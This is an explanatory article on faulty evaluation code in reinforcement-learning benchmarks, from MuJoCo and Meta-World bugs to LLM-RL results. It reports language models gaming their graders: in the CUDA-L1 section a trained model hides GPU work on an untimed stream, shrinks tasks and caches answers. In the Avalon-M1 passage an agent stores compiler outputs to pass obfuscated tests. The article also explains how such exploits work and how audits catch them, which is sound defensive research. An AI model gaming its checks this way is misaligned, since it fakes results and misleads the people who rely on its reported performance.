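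The first fix didn't last. In November 2019 a maintainer restricted Gym's MuJoCo tasks to the older engine, remarking that they didn't really work with version 2.0 anyway. But in February 2022 a user, JamesKCS, followed instructions to install MuJoCo 2.1, ran 10 million random steps and still got only zeros for the contact forces. Users had also complained in the GitHub thread *Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2* that contact forces were part of the reward and shouldn't depend on which combination of software someone had installed.

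Version 4 of the tasks, released in 2022, could calculate contact forces again but left them out of Ant by default because the developers had seen better results without them. In December 2022, a contributor pointed out that the experiment behind this decision had compared scores from two different reward functions, because removing the forces had also removed the penalty for them. Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, a copy of the discussion, includes a maintainer's reply accepting that the original justification was wrong. The penalty could directly explain at most 39 points of any difference the developers saw, and the rest would have to come from how the agents learned.

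The result is that "Ant" has referred to at least four different tasks:

| Version of Ant, with default settings | Numbers observed | Contact forces | Contact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3, before MuJoCo 2.0 | 111 | Working | Working |
| 2 and 3, with MuJoCo 2.0 or later | 111 | Always zero | Always zero |
| 4 | 27 | Left out | Left out |
| 5 | 105 | Working | Working |

For the case in the second row, readers need the version of the physics engine as well as the version of the task to know which reward the agents received.

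A bug also kept Humanoid's contact penalty at zero in version 4, but the effect is harder to bound. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* gives a weight of 0.0000005 and a cap of 10, but describes the cap in two incompatible ways. If the cap applies before the weight, the penalty can't exceed 0.005 points per episode. If it applies afterward, the limit is 10,000 points per episode, which is too high to be useful. Without a cap, a robot would lose one point per timestep only if the squared forces added up to two million, equivalent to a single force of about 1,400 newtons, or the weight of about 140 kilograms. A robot that lands hard on every step might lose a noticeable number of points, while one that moves smoothly would lose very few.

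### An uneven walker and a block lighter than air

Other errors were in the robots and objects themselves. In versions 2 to 4, Walker2d's left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9. Version 5 uses 1.9 for both. According to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, the right foot now slides less and needs more force to move.

The uneven grip of the robot's feet could raise or lower scores. A better grip might help the robot run, but a sliding foot could be easier to drag forward. Agents learned to control the lopsided robot, and every algorithm tested on it faced the same difficulty. Their ranking is therefore fair unless an algorithm depended on the two legs being identical, for example by copying what one leg had learned to the other. Scores from before and after the correction aren't comparable.

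In Pusher, a robot arm has to push a block to a target. The block was less dense than air, which the developers discovered only when corrections in MuJoCo 3 made the task behave strangely. The Farama Foundation stopped the old version of the task from running with MuJoCo 3 and corrected the block in version 5. An earlier physics update, MuJoCo 2.0, had introduced an error.

Two papers' results on "Humanoid-v3" could also come from different robot models, because the developers slightly changed the Humanoid model in Gym 0.21 but kept calling the tasks versions 2 and 3. The Farama Foundation warns that training results from before and after this change are not comparable.

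Some errors affected only the records. The software for the Ant task reports each part of the reward separately, and it sometimes reported the contact penalty in place of the motor penalty. This did not change the total reward, but it would have misled anyone using the breakdown to work out why an agent was losing points.

### Two reward functions under one name

The reversal that DanielTakeshi feared happened in a different benchmark, Meta-World, which has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a door or picking up an object and placing it. Researchers use it to test whether one agent can learn many tasks at once. The two main sets, MT10 and MT50, contain 10 and 50 tasks, and the score is the average success rate.

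Meta-World's developers later replaced the benchmark's original reward functions but kept its name. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) calls the two versions V1 and V2. In the picking-and-placing task, the V1 reward starts slightly below zero and reaches around 1,200 per step on success, while the V2 reward rises from 0 to 10. Both versions define success the same way, so the published success rates looked comparable. But the agents had learned from different rewards, and V2 was much easier to learn from.

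McLean and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the rewards. Many of the algorithms train a network to predict future reward, and under V1 that network had to predict rewards of very different sizes for different tasks. V2 gives rewards of similar size for every task. When they trained a standard algorithm under both, its prediction errors were much smaller and its success rate was higher with V2.

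They then retrained several methods ten times under each set of rewards. Three of these, MOORE, Soft Modularization (SM) and PaCo, are network designs for sharing knowledge between tasks, and were compared in the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Tasks and source of the score | SM | PaCo | MOORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT10, as published in 2024 | 71.8 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
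| MT10, retrained with V1 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 61.4 |
| MT10, retrained with V2 | 84.9 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| MT50, as published in 2024 | 61.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| MT50, retrained with V1 | 60.6 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| MT50, retrained with V2 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

SM's published scores almost exactly match its scores when retrained on V1, while MOORE's MT10 score came from V2. PaCo's score is very unlikely to have come from V1, where it succeeded in only 26.2 per cent of episodes. The 2024 comparison therefore set MOORE and PaCo, trained on the easier V2 rewards, against SM, trained on the harder V1 rewards.

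This changed the ranking of the methods. In the published MT10 results, SM comes last, nearly 17 points behind MOORE. When all three methods train on the same rewards, SM comes first with either version. Its 1.7-point lead over MOORE with V2 may be chance, but MOORE's large apparent advantage is gone.

The retrained scores don't settle how good MOORE is, because they fall below the published ones for both MOORE and PaCo under V2. The new implementations may differ from the originals in some way that matters. A comparison more generous to MOORE keeps its published score and replaces only the outdated baseline:

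- Published gain over SM on MT10: 88.7 − 71.8 = 16.9 points.
- Gain over SM retrained with V2: 88.7 − 84.9 = 3.8 points.

By the same calculation, PaCo's advantage over SM falls from 13.6 points to 0.5. The mismatch had lowered the baseline by about 13 points, which inflated both newer methods' advantage over it by the same amount. On MT50 the baseline rises by less than 5 points, and MOORE still leads by 7.1 points.

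The reward change didn't affect every kind of algorithm. McLean and colleagues also tested MAML and RL², two methods that learn how to adapt to unfamiliar tasks. The reward version made no significant difference to MAML, but RL² did much worse with V1, probably because its input includes past rewards, which had not been rescaled.

The researchers behind this audit couldn't reproduce the published results for another method, PCGrad. They suspect that its developers used an early version of Meta-World that no longer exists, in which case nobody can now check those scores. Their release lets users choose between the V1 and V2 rewards instead of adding a third set. They also advise others to run baselines themselves rather than copy scores from earlier papers. Three of the researchers had helped create the original benchmark.

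### Two Hoppers

Different versions of a task can rank algorithms differently even when neither version contains a mistake. Gym's Hopper and the Hopper in the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of MuJoCo tasks, are both one-legged robots that have to hop forward. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, tested whether algorithms that do well on one also do well on the other.

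The tasks differ in three main ways. DeepMind's Hopper has an extra joint in its torso. Its reward per step is always between 0 and 1, so the highest possible return is 1,000. A fall doesn't end the episode, but the robot earns nothing while it is on the ground.

Voelcker and colleagues trained three algorithms on both tasks for 500,000 steps, with 30 runs each. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model that predicts the effects of the robot's actions. The original papers for all three reported results on Gym's version. On that version, MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better. On DeepMind's version, SAC did poorly, and MBPO and ALM earned no reward.

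Gym ends the episode after a fall, which spares an agent from spending hundreds of steps on the ground, but this rule can't explain ALM's failure on DeepMind's Hopper. When the researchers switched the rule off in Gym, MBPO had trouble, but SAC and ALM earned about as much as before. TD-MPC2, another model-based algorithm, does well on the DeepMind version, so ALM's failure doesn't show that learning a model is a bad idea for this robot.

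The rule did matter for a fourth algorithm, DIAYN, which receives no reward from the task and learns behaviours that are easy to tell apart. Its developers had shown it discovering several kinds of movement with Gym's Hopper. When Voelcker and colleagues ran it on DeepMind's version, the robot went straight into a different pose for each "skill" and held it. Poses are easy to tell apart, and that version did not end the episode when the robot lay down. The original demonstration was genuine, but the variety of movement had depended partly on an environment rule that seemed unrelated to the algorithm.

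The scores in this case don't need correcting. The two Hopper tasks belong to separately named collections, so a reader can see which one a paper used. But an algorithm that does better on Hopper isn't necessarily better at controlling legged robots.

### Inflated, lowered or incomparable

The errors and changes fall into different groups depending on the claim a score was meant to support:

| Error or change | Effect on reported results |
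|---|---|
| Upright reward after a fall | Added at most 1 point per episode in Ant and Walker2d, or 5 in Humanoid, but probably slowed learning |
| Contact forces stuck at zero in Ant | Removed a penalty of at most 39 points, but also removed information, so the net effect could be a rise or a fall |
| Contact penalty stuck at zero in Humanoid | Raised the score for the same behaviour by an unknown amount |
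| Uneven friction in Walker2d | Unknown direction, and scores from version 5 are not comparable with earlier ones |
| Humanoid model changed without a new version number | Broke comparisons |
| Two sets of rewards in Meta-World | Inflated the gains of two methods on MT10 by about 13 points |
| Two versions of Hopper | No error, but rankings on one don't carry over to the other |

Only Meta-World clearly qualifies as silent inflation, and there the error was in the baseline. The 39-point inflation in Ant would matter only if two methods were almost tied and researchers had tested them with different versions of MuJoCo. No agent had to discover any of these flaws to benefit from them, so they are not exploits. Walker2d had mismatched feet from 2018 until 2024, which shows how long people can overlook or fail to fix an error in software that almost everyone in a field uses.

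## How has faulty evaluation code inflated results for language models trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model that writes code can find errors in the software that scores it more easily than a simulated robot can, because its programs run on the same machine as the grading program. In July 2025, researchers announced that a model trained by reinforcement learning had made graphics-chip programs run 17.7 times as fast on average. The corrected average speedup is 3.12 times, and the median is 1.42 times.

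### A program as the grader

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program sets the reward by checking the model's answer. It might compare a maths answer with the known solution, or run code that the model has written. The prompt is the observation, the model's whole answer can be treated as one action, and the episode usually ends after that answer.

One common algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares the answers with one another:

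normalised reward = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive value more likely and answers with a negative value less likely. A false reward therefore also affects the honest answers in its group. Suppose the model writes four programs and the reward is how many times faster each one runs than a reference program (these numbers are invented):

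| Program | Measured speedup | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, no faster | 1.0 | −0.59 |
| Honest, slightly faster | 1.1 | −0.58 |
| Honest, fastest | 1.2 | −0.57 |
| Fools the timer | 20 | +1.73 |

The third program is a real improvement, but training would discourage it because the false result has raised the group's average to 5.8.

### A timer that covered only one stream

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a model on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 programming tasks for graphics chips, or GPUs. Each task comes with a reference program written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The model has to write a replacement that produces the same output in less time, ideally with its own kernels, which are programs that run directly on the GPU. CUDA is Nvidia's system for writing them. The reward for a correct program is:

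speedup = running time of the reference / running time of the new program

A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. It carries out the commands in one stream in order, but it can work on several streams at once. KernelBench measured time by placing a start marker and an end marker in the main stream. Suppose the reference takes 10 milliseconds, and the new program does exactly the same computation on a second stream (again, the numbers are invented):

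1. The GPU reaches the start marker in the main stream at 0 milliseconds.
2. The program sends its 10 milliseconds of work to the second stream.
3. The main stream has almost nothing to do, so the GPU reaches the end marker at 0.5 milliseconds.
4. The evaluation code waits for every stream to finish, which happens at 10 milliseconds.
5. It subtracts one marker from the other and records a running time of 0.5 milliseconds.

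The recorded speedup is 10 / 0.5 = 20, while the true speedup is 1. The evaluation code waits for the second stream only after the GPU has recorded the end time. By then the full output may be ready, so a correctness check can pass. Li and colleagues fixed this by making the main stream wait for the program's other streams before reaching the end marker, which would give a measured time of 10 milliseconds in this example.

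In the initial implementation, 82 of the 250 programs used this exploit, and the overall speedup was 18×. If the other 168 programs had averaged 3.12×, the later corrected figure, those 82 would have had to average about 48×.

In the timing procedure Li and colleagues describe, each test has its own GPU, runs the two programs in random order, and repeats them for 30 minutes. If a speedup exceeds 3×, a second GPU of the same type has to reproduce it to within 10 per cent. These precautions deal with random variation, but a program that runs its work on another, untimed stream would get the same false time on the second GPU.

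The training method could also have spread the exploit. Each prompt contained earlier programs with their scores, and the model had to explain why some were faster before writing a new one. High-scoring programs were more likely to be chosen for these prompts, so an undetected exploit could appear in later prompts as an example to learn from.

The model found two other exploits. It reduced the size of the task, for instance by processing fewer inputs at a time, and it stored answers to return when a later input occupied the same place in memory. The published prompt forbids both. Li and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to inspect programs after a sudden jump in reward, and it identified exploits over 60 per cent of the time. They also limited extreme rewards to 1.5 standard deviations. In the table above, that would reduce the false program's reward from 1.73 to 1.5, still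 the highest of the four.

### From 17.7× to 3.12×

Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and discuss papers, still displays an early abstract of *CUDA-L1*, with the average of 17.7× and a peak of 449×. By the eighth version of the paper, dated 29 October 2025, the average was 3.12× and the peak 120×. *CUDA-L1* appeared with the same figures at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The speedups fell on every type of GPU for which both abstracts give a figure:

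| GPU | Mean in the early abstract | Mean at ICLR 2026 | Median at ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (used for training) | 17.7× | 3.12× | 1.42× |
| H100 | 17.8× | 3.85× | 1.32× |
| L40 | 16.5× | 3.13× | 1.31× |
| RTX 3090 | 19.0× | 2.51× | 1.18× |
| H20 | 13.9× | 2.38× | 1.34× |

The early headline figure of 17.7× is nearly the same as the 18× that Li and colleagues later attributed to the timing exploit, so the exploit probably inflated it. Their paper says they identified the exploit during initial training, but not whether that was before they published the first abstract. DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1* (2025), the team's web page about the project, calls the 18× speedups "entirely fake". The page is dated 21 July 2025, the day the team submitted the paper, but it contains the corrected results, so the team must have revised it later.

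Outside programmers found the problem independently. One of them wrote on the Hugging Face page that a group had tested some of the programs and found severe errors in every problem it examined. The timer didn't wait for other streams, and some programs gave correct answers during the warm-up runs but wrong ones afterwards. The group also objected that the new programs used speed settings already available in PyTorch, while the reference programs did not. The commenter retested five randomly chosen problems and found speedups below 1.5× after correcting the timing and removing those settings.

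The team replied that it had fixed the "time synchronization issue" and added comparisons with stronger baselines. Its comment introducing the model, higher up the same page, already gives the average as 3.12×, so the team may have made some of the corrections before this exchange.

The faulty timer most likely caused the bulk of the fall in speedup from 17.7× to 3.12×. No published comparison fixes only the timer, so how much the other exploits contributed is unknown. The stronger baselines can't explain the fall, because the 3.12× figure is still measured against KernelBench's original reference programs.

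### Why the mean is more than twice the median

The corrected results are very uneven. A quarter of the programs achieved 1.17× or less, half 1.42× or less, and three quarters 2.25× or less. The fastest reached 120×, which alone adds 120 / 250 = 0.48 to the mean. Without it, the mean would be about 2.65×.

Averaging speedups also exaggerates the total time saved. If two tasks each take 10 milliseconds, and a model makes one of them 120 times as fast and leaves the other unchanged, the average speedup is 60.5×. But the total time falls only from 20 milliseconds to about 10.1, so the pair runs about twice as fast.

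The largest speedups also depended on peculiarities of the tasks. According to DeepReinforce, the 120× program checks whether a particular setting is zero and, if so, skips the computation and returns zeros. That is correct for the benchmark's settings, but it is little evidence of the model's ability to write fast GPU code. In another task, the reference program multiplied a large matrix by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that was zero off its diagonal. The model replaced this with a single line of PyTorch that multiplies each row by one number, for a speedup of 64×. This is a real improvement on a wasteful reference program, but it required no new CUDA code.

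Before *CUDA-L1* appeared, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, had warned in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (February 2025) that KernelBench had many limitations. METR's filters removed 43 tasks, according to the Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*. Some of these tasks had answers that never changed, such as the average of a list of numbers that always adds up to 1.

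### Stronger reference programs

Li and colleagues later compared the model's programs with reference programs sped up by `torch.compile`, PyTorch's automatic optimiser, and by CUDA Graphs, which record a series of GPU commands once and replay it with less overhead. These comparisons give a better idea of what the model added.

| Reference program | Mean speedup | Median speedup | Lower quartile |
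|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench's original | 3.12× | 1.42× | 1.17× |
| With `torch.compile` | 2.77× | 1.72× | 1.14× |
| With CUDA Graphs | 2.81× | 1.20× | 0.95× |

A speedup below 1 means the new program is slower, so more than a quarter of the model's programs were slower than the version with CUDA Graphs. On the tasks that combine several operations or contain a whole neural network, the median advantage was only 8 per cent.

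DeepReinforce's account of one task supports the outside programmers' complaint about speedups that came from existing settings. The model made an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, run 3.4 times as fast by using CUDA Graphs and two other changes, but those two changes gave no benefit without CUDA Graphs. Comparing the result with the plain reference program therefore credited the model with a feature that PyTorch users could already switch on.

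The median in the second row is higher than the median against the original reference programs, so `torch.compile` must have made some of those programs slower, making it a weaker baseline on those tasks.

### Other faults in KernelBench

*CUDA-L1* and *Kevin* (2025) both describe models trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels, and both projects had trouble with the KernelBench benchmark. *Kevin* reports a fault in how KernelBench checked answers. The evaluation code ran the reference program first, and the new program could then receive the same block of memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. A program that calculated only part of its output could therefore pass. The Scaling Intelligence Lab, the Stanford group behind KernelBench, saw the extreme case, in which a program did nothing and passed.

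Many tasks were also too small to time properly. A GPU takes a short, roughly fixed time to start each kernel, and on a tiny task this startup can take longer than the computation. One simple operation finished in 0.013 milliseconds on an H100, so a program could appear much faster by starting fewer kernels, even if its calculation was no more efficient. The Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged that task until it took 6.97 milliseconds and adjusted other tasks to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds.

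The group also published a test that would expose many false times, based on the most work a GPU can physically do. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 tables takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion of them per second at the precision used in the example:

shortest possible time = 137 billion / 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.138 milliseconds

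Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds but can overlap with the arithmetic, so the whole multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. A program with a recorded time of 0.05 milliseconds must be skipping work or doing some of it outside the timed period. This test can miss smaller amounts of hidden or skipped work. If an ordinary program takes 0.4 milliseconds, one that hides half its work on another stream might record 0.2, which is still above the limit.

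Evaluators who know about the hidden-stream exploit still encounter it. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer benchmark built around these hardware limits, found it in 100 programs submitted by AI agents, or 2.5 per cent of submissions. Its checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5 per cent) for exploits of all kinds, most commonly for calculating with less precise numbers than the task required.

### Gains measured from too low a starting point

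The timing fault inflated the trained model's score. In research on mathematical reasoning, the suspected errors mostly lowered the untrained model's score, just as the outdated rewards in Meta-World had lowered a baseline. Chandak and colleagues compared the untrained models' scores in seven prominent papers with scores for the same models from their developers or from a standardised evaluation.

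A language model's score on a maths test depends on more than its ability at maths. The evaluation code has to locate the final answer in the model's text, so a correct answer in an unexpected format can count as wrong. A low limit on length can cut the model off before it finishes. The score also depends on whether the prompt includes worked examples, and on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next word. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the audit, gives the suspected problem in each paper:

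- *Spurious Rewards* started from a score far below the model's real performance.
- In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, the untrained model had trouble following the answer format. In the usual format it scored higher than the trained model.
- *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reported a rise from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, after training on a single problem. The audit questions the temperature and says that the tests before and after training used different procedures.
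- *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* tested the untrained model without worked examples and in a poor format. With examples, it did at least as well as the trained one.
- *Reinforcing General Reasoners without Verifiers* used a temperature of zero, although the model's documentation warns that this harms performance.
- *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* also used too low a temperature.
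- *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* gave starting scores well below those that others had measured, probably because of its settings.

The numbers are clearest for *Spurious Rewards*, which reported that the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly at maths even when its rewards were random. The paper gave the model's starting score on MATH-500 as 49.4 per cent, while the standardised evaluation gave 64.3. Graphcore Research's review of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, estimated the remaining gains by subtracting about 15 points from each reported gain. The table subtracts the exact difference, 14.9 points.

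| What earned a reward in training | Reported gain, in points | Gain over the higher starting score |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the answer in the required format | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Giving a particular wrong answer | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| Giving the model's own most frequent answer | 26.5 | 11.6 |
| Giving the correct answer | 28.8 | 13.9 |

The correction most weakens the claim that random rewards work nearly as well as correct ones. Random rewards produced 74 per cent of the gain from correct rewards in the reported figures, but only 47 per cent after the subtraction. The gain from rewarding the format almost disappears, which makes sense if that training mainly taught the model to present its answers in a form the evaluation code could read.

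These corrected gains are rough, because Chandak and colleagues compared published scores without retesting the models. The subtraction assumes that a better evaluation would raise the untrained model's score but not the trained model's. If it raised both by 15 points, the original gain would stand. Training probably does make a model less sensitive to a bad test format, so the true gain likely lies between the figures in the two columns. Running both models under the same good settings would measure it directly.

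Some of the comparisons also gave the untrained models an advantage, because only those models saw worked examples. Chandak and colleagues accept that this is not entirely fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the *Spurious Rewards* team, acknowledges that different prompts give different baselines but maintains that the team's original findings hold across several of them. It also reports that using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 per cent over its default prompt. The placeholder text also beat the prompt from the standardised evaluation, so even 64.3 per cent may understate what the untrained model can do.

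The placeholder text can't have taught the model any maths. That fits Chandak and colleagues' view that better prompts and settings could reproduce much of the gain from training. It also fits the team's own explanation that training with random rewards amplifies habits the model already has, such as reasoning by writing out code without running it. The model did this in 65 per cent of its answers before training and over 90 per cent afterwards. The version of the paper published at the ICML conference in 2026 still reports the large gains in its abstract, at 21.4 points for random rewards and 29.1 for correct ones.

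*Spurious Rewards* also reported that the effect often failed to appear in other model families, including Llama and OLMo. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, link such contradictory findings to how well a model already suits the task. A surprising result with one Qwen model is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, even if its baseline is correct.

Other problems can inflate results even when researchers use better settings for the untrained model. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out that researchers sometimes test the trained model with a larger computing budget than the untrained one. Training can also lead a model to guess confidently where it used to decline to answer, which can raise its accuracy without improving its reasoning. If the test problems were in the model's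 original training data, a higher score may partly reflect better recall.

### A corrected comparison in emergency medicine

Faults in evaluation code can also change a comparison between two finished models. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) presents a reinforcement-learning environment in which a language model handles simulated emergency patients by looking up records, ordering tests and arranging transfers. Dent used it to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but not to train them. After circulating a set of results, Dent found six bugs in the software.

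| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts passed, as circulated | 26.8% | 4.6% |
| Attempts passed, corrected | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Average reward, as circulated | 0.730 | 0.264 |
| Average reward, corrected | 0.634 | 0.546 |

Claude leads GPT-5.4 on both measures before and after the correction, although Dent describes the change as a reordering of the two models. The correction reduced Claude's lead from passing almost six times as often as GPT-5.4 in the circulated results to about twice as often.

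Some of the software's tools had faulty definitions or failed to record actions properly. These bugs hurt GPT-5.4 more because it followed the definitions literally, while Claude read the error messages and adapted. Other bugs made the scoring too generous. When Dent applied the corrected scoring rules to the old recordings, 602 judgements changed from satisfied to unsatisfied and only nine changed the other way. Dent made all six repairs together and never tested them separately, so nobody knows how much each bug contributed to Claude's exaggerated lead.

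## Why do these bugs go unnoticed, and what finds them?

None of the main flaws in the earlier cases produced an error message. People exposed them between a few months and about three years after publication. In the table, "introduced" is the year the affected software or result appeared.

| Flaw | Introduced | Exposed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari emulator repeats games exactly | 2013 | 2014 | Training networks on static instead of the screen |
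| PPO's Atlantis score probably ignored the time limit | 2017 | 2019 | Noticing that the score was too high for a 30-minute game |
| Contact forces stuck at zero in Ant | 2018 | 2019 | Taking random actions and looking at the observations |
| StarCraft battles on a map always start the same way | 2019 | 2022 | Training agents that saw only the clock |
| Habitat agents slide along walls | 2019 | 2019 | Running the same agents on a physical robot |
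| Sliding left on in FGPrompt | 2023 | 2025 | Reading the code of six projects |
| Meta-World comparison mixed two reward functions | 2024 | 2025 | Retraining each method with both |
| GPU timer ignored work on other streams | 2025 | 2025 | Inspecting and re-timing the model's programs |
| Untrained language models scored too low | 2025 | 2025 | Comparing the baselines with scores published elsewhere |

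Sliding appears twice because exposing it in 2019 did not change Habitat's default. The table omits undiscovered flaws, so we can't infer a typical delay from it.

Members of the original teams did much of this work. They took part in the audits of SMAC, Habitat and Meta-World, and in the one that showed an Atari-playing agent had memorised its moves. They already knew the software well, and a benchmark whose developers have moved on may have nobody who does.

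### Why a wrong score looks normal

Researchers usually install an environment from a library and accept its default settings, and they are unlikely to report a setting they never chose. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao et al., 2025) traced the effect of one such default. OpenAI's Baselines library, which contains the original PPO code, ran Atari games through Gym, where an episode could last longer than 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play. Two newer libraries used Gymnasium, which stopped every episode at 108,000 frames.

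In Atlantis, where a competent agent never dies, Baselines averaged 2,088,141 points with Gym's default time limit and 848,218 with the shorter one. The published PPO score that Toromanoff and colleagues judged almost certainly wrong was 2,311,815, so the default limit probably more than doubled it.

Old settings also spread when researchers copy scores from earlier papers. Machado and colleagues say that Atari papers compared results from different test procedures partly because retesting an earlier method takes a lot of computing.

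Researchers usually check a new method by comparing it with a baseline, which can't reveal a flaw that raises both scores. If every agent slides along walls, the scores still form a plausible ranking. Agreement between laboratories doesn't reveal such a flaw either when they all run the same software. SMAC had more than 600 citations by the time Ellis and colleagues published their blind agents' results.

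A single average score can also hide a bug. Gou and Lu changed one value in the data passing between an environment and the training program. In Hopper, this moved the final return by a median of 197 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 259 from changing only the random seed, so anyone looking only at the final score would have attributed the difference to chance.

### The bias in debugging

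Developers look for a bug when an agent does worse than expected, but they may simply believe the result when it does better. As an invented example, suppose that 100 bugs lower scores and 100 raise them. Suppose developers investigate 80 per cent of surprising falls but only 10 per cent of surprising rises, and fix every bug they investigate.

- Of the faults that lower scores, 20 survive.
- Of the faults that raise scores, 90 survive.
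- The share of surviving faults that inflate results is 90 / (90 + 20) ≈ 82 per cent.

This can happen even if every researcher is honest and bugs are equally likely to raise or lower scores. The bias probably runs the other way for baselines, because a weak baseline makes the new method look good and gives the new method's developers less reason to investigate. The outdated Meta-World scores and the poorly tested language models both fit this pattern, although neither case shows what the researchers were thinking.

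*There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) provides some experimental evidence for a related bias. In the study, 1,036 applicants for research jobs at the World Bank read about real trials that had all found positive effects, then analysed data from an invented trial of a teaching programme. The data used 99 to mark a missing test score, as the accompanying notes explained. The true effect was about zero, but applicants who treated 99 as a real score got a false result. For a randomly chosen half, the first false result was positive, as they expected, and for the others it was negative.

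The main analysis covered 788 applicants who could run the required calculation. Only 7.8 per cent of those who would have got the expected result spotted the error, and an unexpected result raised the rate by 1.4 percentage points, or almost a fifth. The evidence for this difference is weak, because its p-value was about 0.05 and the estimate relies partly on a comparison that Ferman and Finamor had not planned. The planned comparison alone gave a difference of 1.0 percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.61). The experiment also varied only whether a result was expected, and Ferman and Finamor only conjecture that the effect extends to welcome results.

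With these measured rates, the calculation above gives a very different answer:

share that inflates = (1 − 0.078) / ((1 − 0.078) + (1 − 0.092)) ≈ 50.4 per cent

The surviving faults are split almost evenly between those that help results and those that hurt them, because most applicants missed the error in both cases. They would strongly favor inflated results only if researchers caught most of the faults that hurt their results. That is plausible in reinforcement learning, where a team may spend months investigating an agent that doesn't learn and stop once it does, but nobody has measured how often researchers catch each kind of fault.

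Lists of known bugs probably lean towards faults that lower scores, because developers usually ask for help when an agent fails. *µPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2,787 items from GitHub and Stack Exchange to catalogue real faults in reinforcement-learning programs. The most common entry, with 15 cases, was a poorly designed reward function, and many others described something missing or badly tuned.

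### Policies that ought to fail

One easy audit is to score a policy that does nothing, acts at random or receives no observations. τ-bench, for example, tests language models as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. It checks whether the company's database ends up in the correct state and, for some tasks, whether the agent's reply contains required text. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the shop tasks.

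This is because some customers ask for things the company should refuse, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and so does ignoring the customer. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found the same weakness in 5 of 115 shop tasks.

Random answers can expose a badly designed score. In one environment used to train the language model in *Avalon-M1*, agents wrote cryptographic software that had to accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones. The environment multiplied the two success rates. Accepting everything scored 1 × 0 = 0, but flipping a coin scored 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In a simulation, a coin-flipper would have earned about 12,200 points over the whole task, eight times as many as a partly complete real program. Youden's J, a standard measure that the *Avalon-M1* team used for problems like this, removes the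 advantage:

J = share of valid inputs accepted + share of invalid inputs rejected − 1

Both the coin-flipper and a program that accepts everything now score zero.

A policy that ignores its observations can also succeed in an environment without bugs. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) controlled walking robots with repeating signals that didn't depend on observations and had only tens of adjustable parameters. The method also worked on a physical robot. Some walking tasks need little sensing, so a high score on them is weak evidence that an agent responds to its surroundings.

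Policies like these reveal only flaws that an agent can benefit from without skill. An agent that does nothing never touches a wall, so it would fail in Habitat whether sliding is on or off.

### Small disturbances

Sticky actions and shuffled StarCraft armies exposed policies that depended on repetition. But a disturbance exposes an exploit only if it changes something the exploit relies on. In the *Avalon-M1* training run, for example, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. The agent had access to an existing compiler for other steps, so it ran that compiler on the public test programs and stored the outputs in a table.

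The environment already tried to block stored answers by renaming variables and changing the spacing in the test programs before scoring. The agent's table of stored answers ignored names and spacing, so it still matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest attempt. When the developers changed the code itself, for example by adding redundant brackets, the table failed on 98.6 per cent of programs. They consider newly generated test programs the only complete fix.

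### A second implementation

Two programs meant to implement the same algorithm should get similar results. Hundal and colleagues trained five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, with the same settings and five runs per game. Three implementations beat a professional human tester in half of their runs, while the other two did so in fewer than 15 per cent.

Even the three better programs differed significantly in nine games. Chance alone would produce two or three such differences among 56 games, but the gap in Atlantis was far too large to be due to chance. Giving all three programs the same time limit removed the difference in three games. Hundal and colleagues also ruled out two differences in how the programs updated their networks as causes, which left the other six games unexplained.

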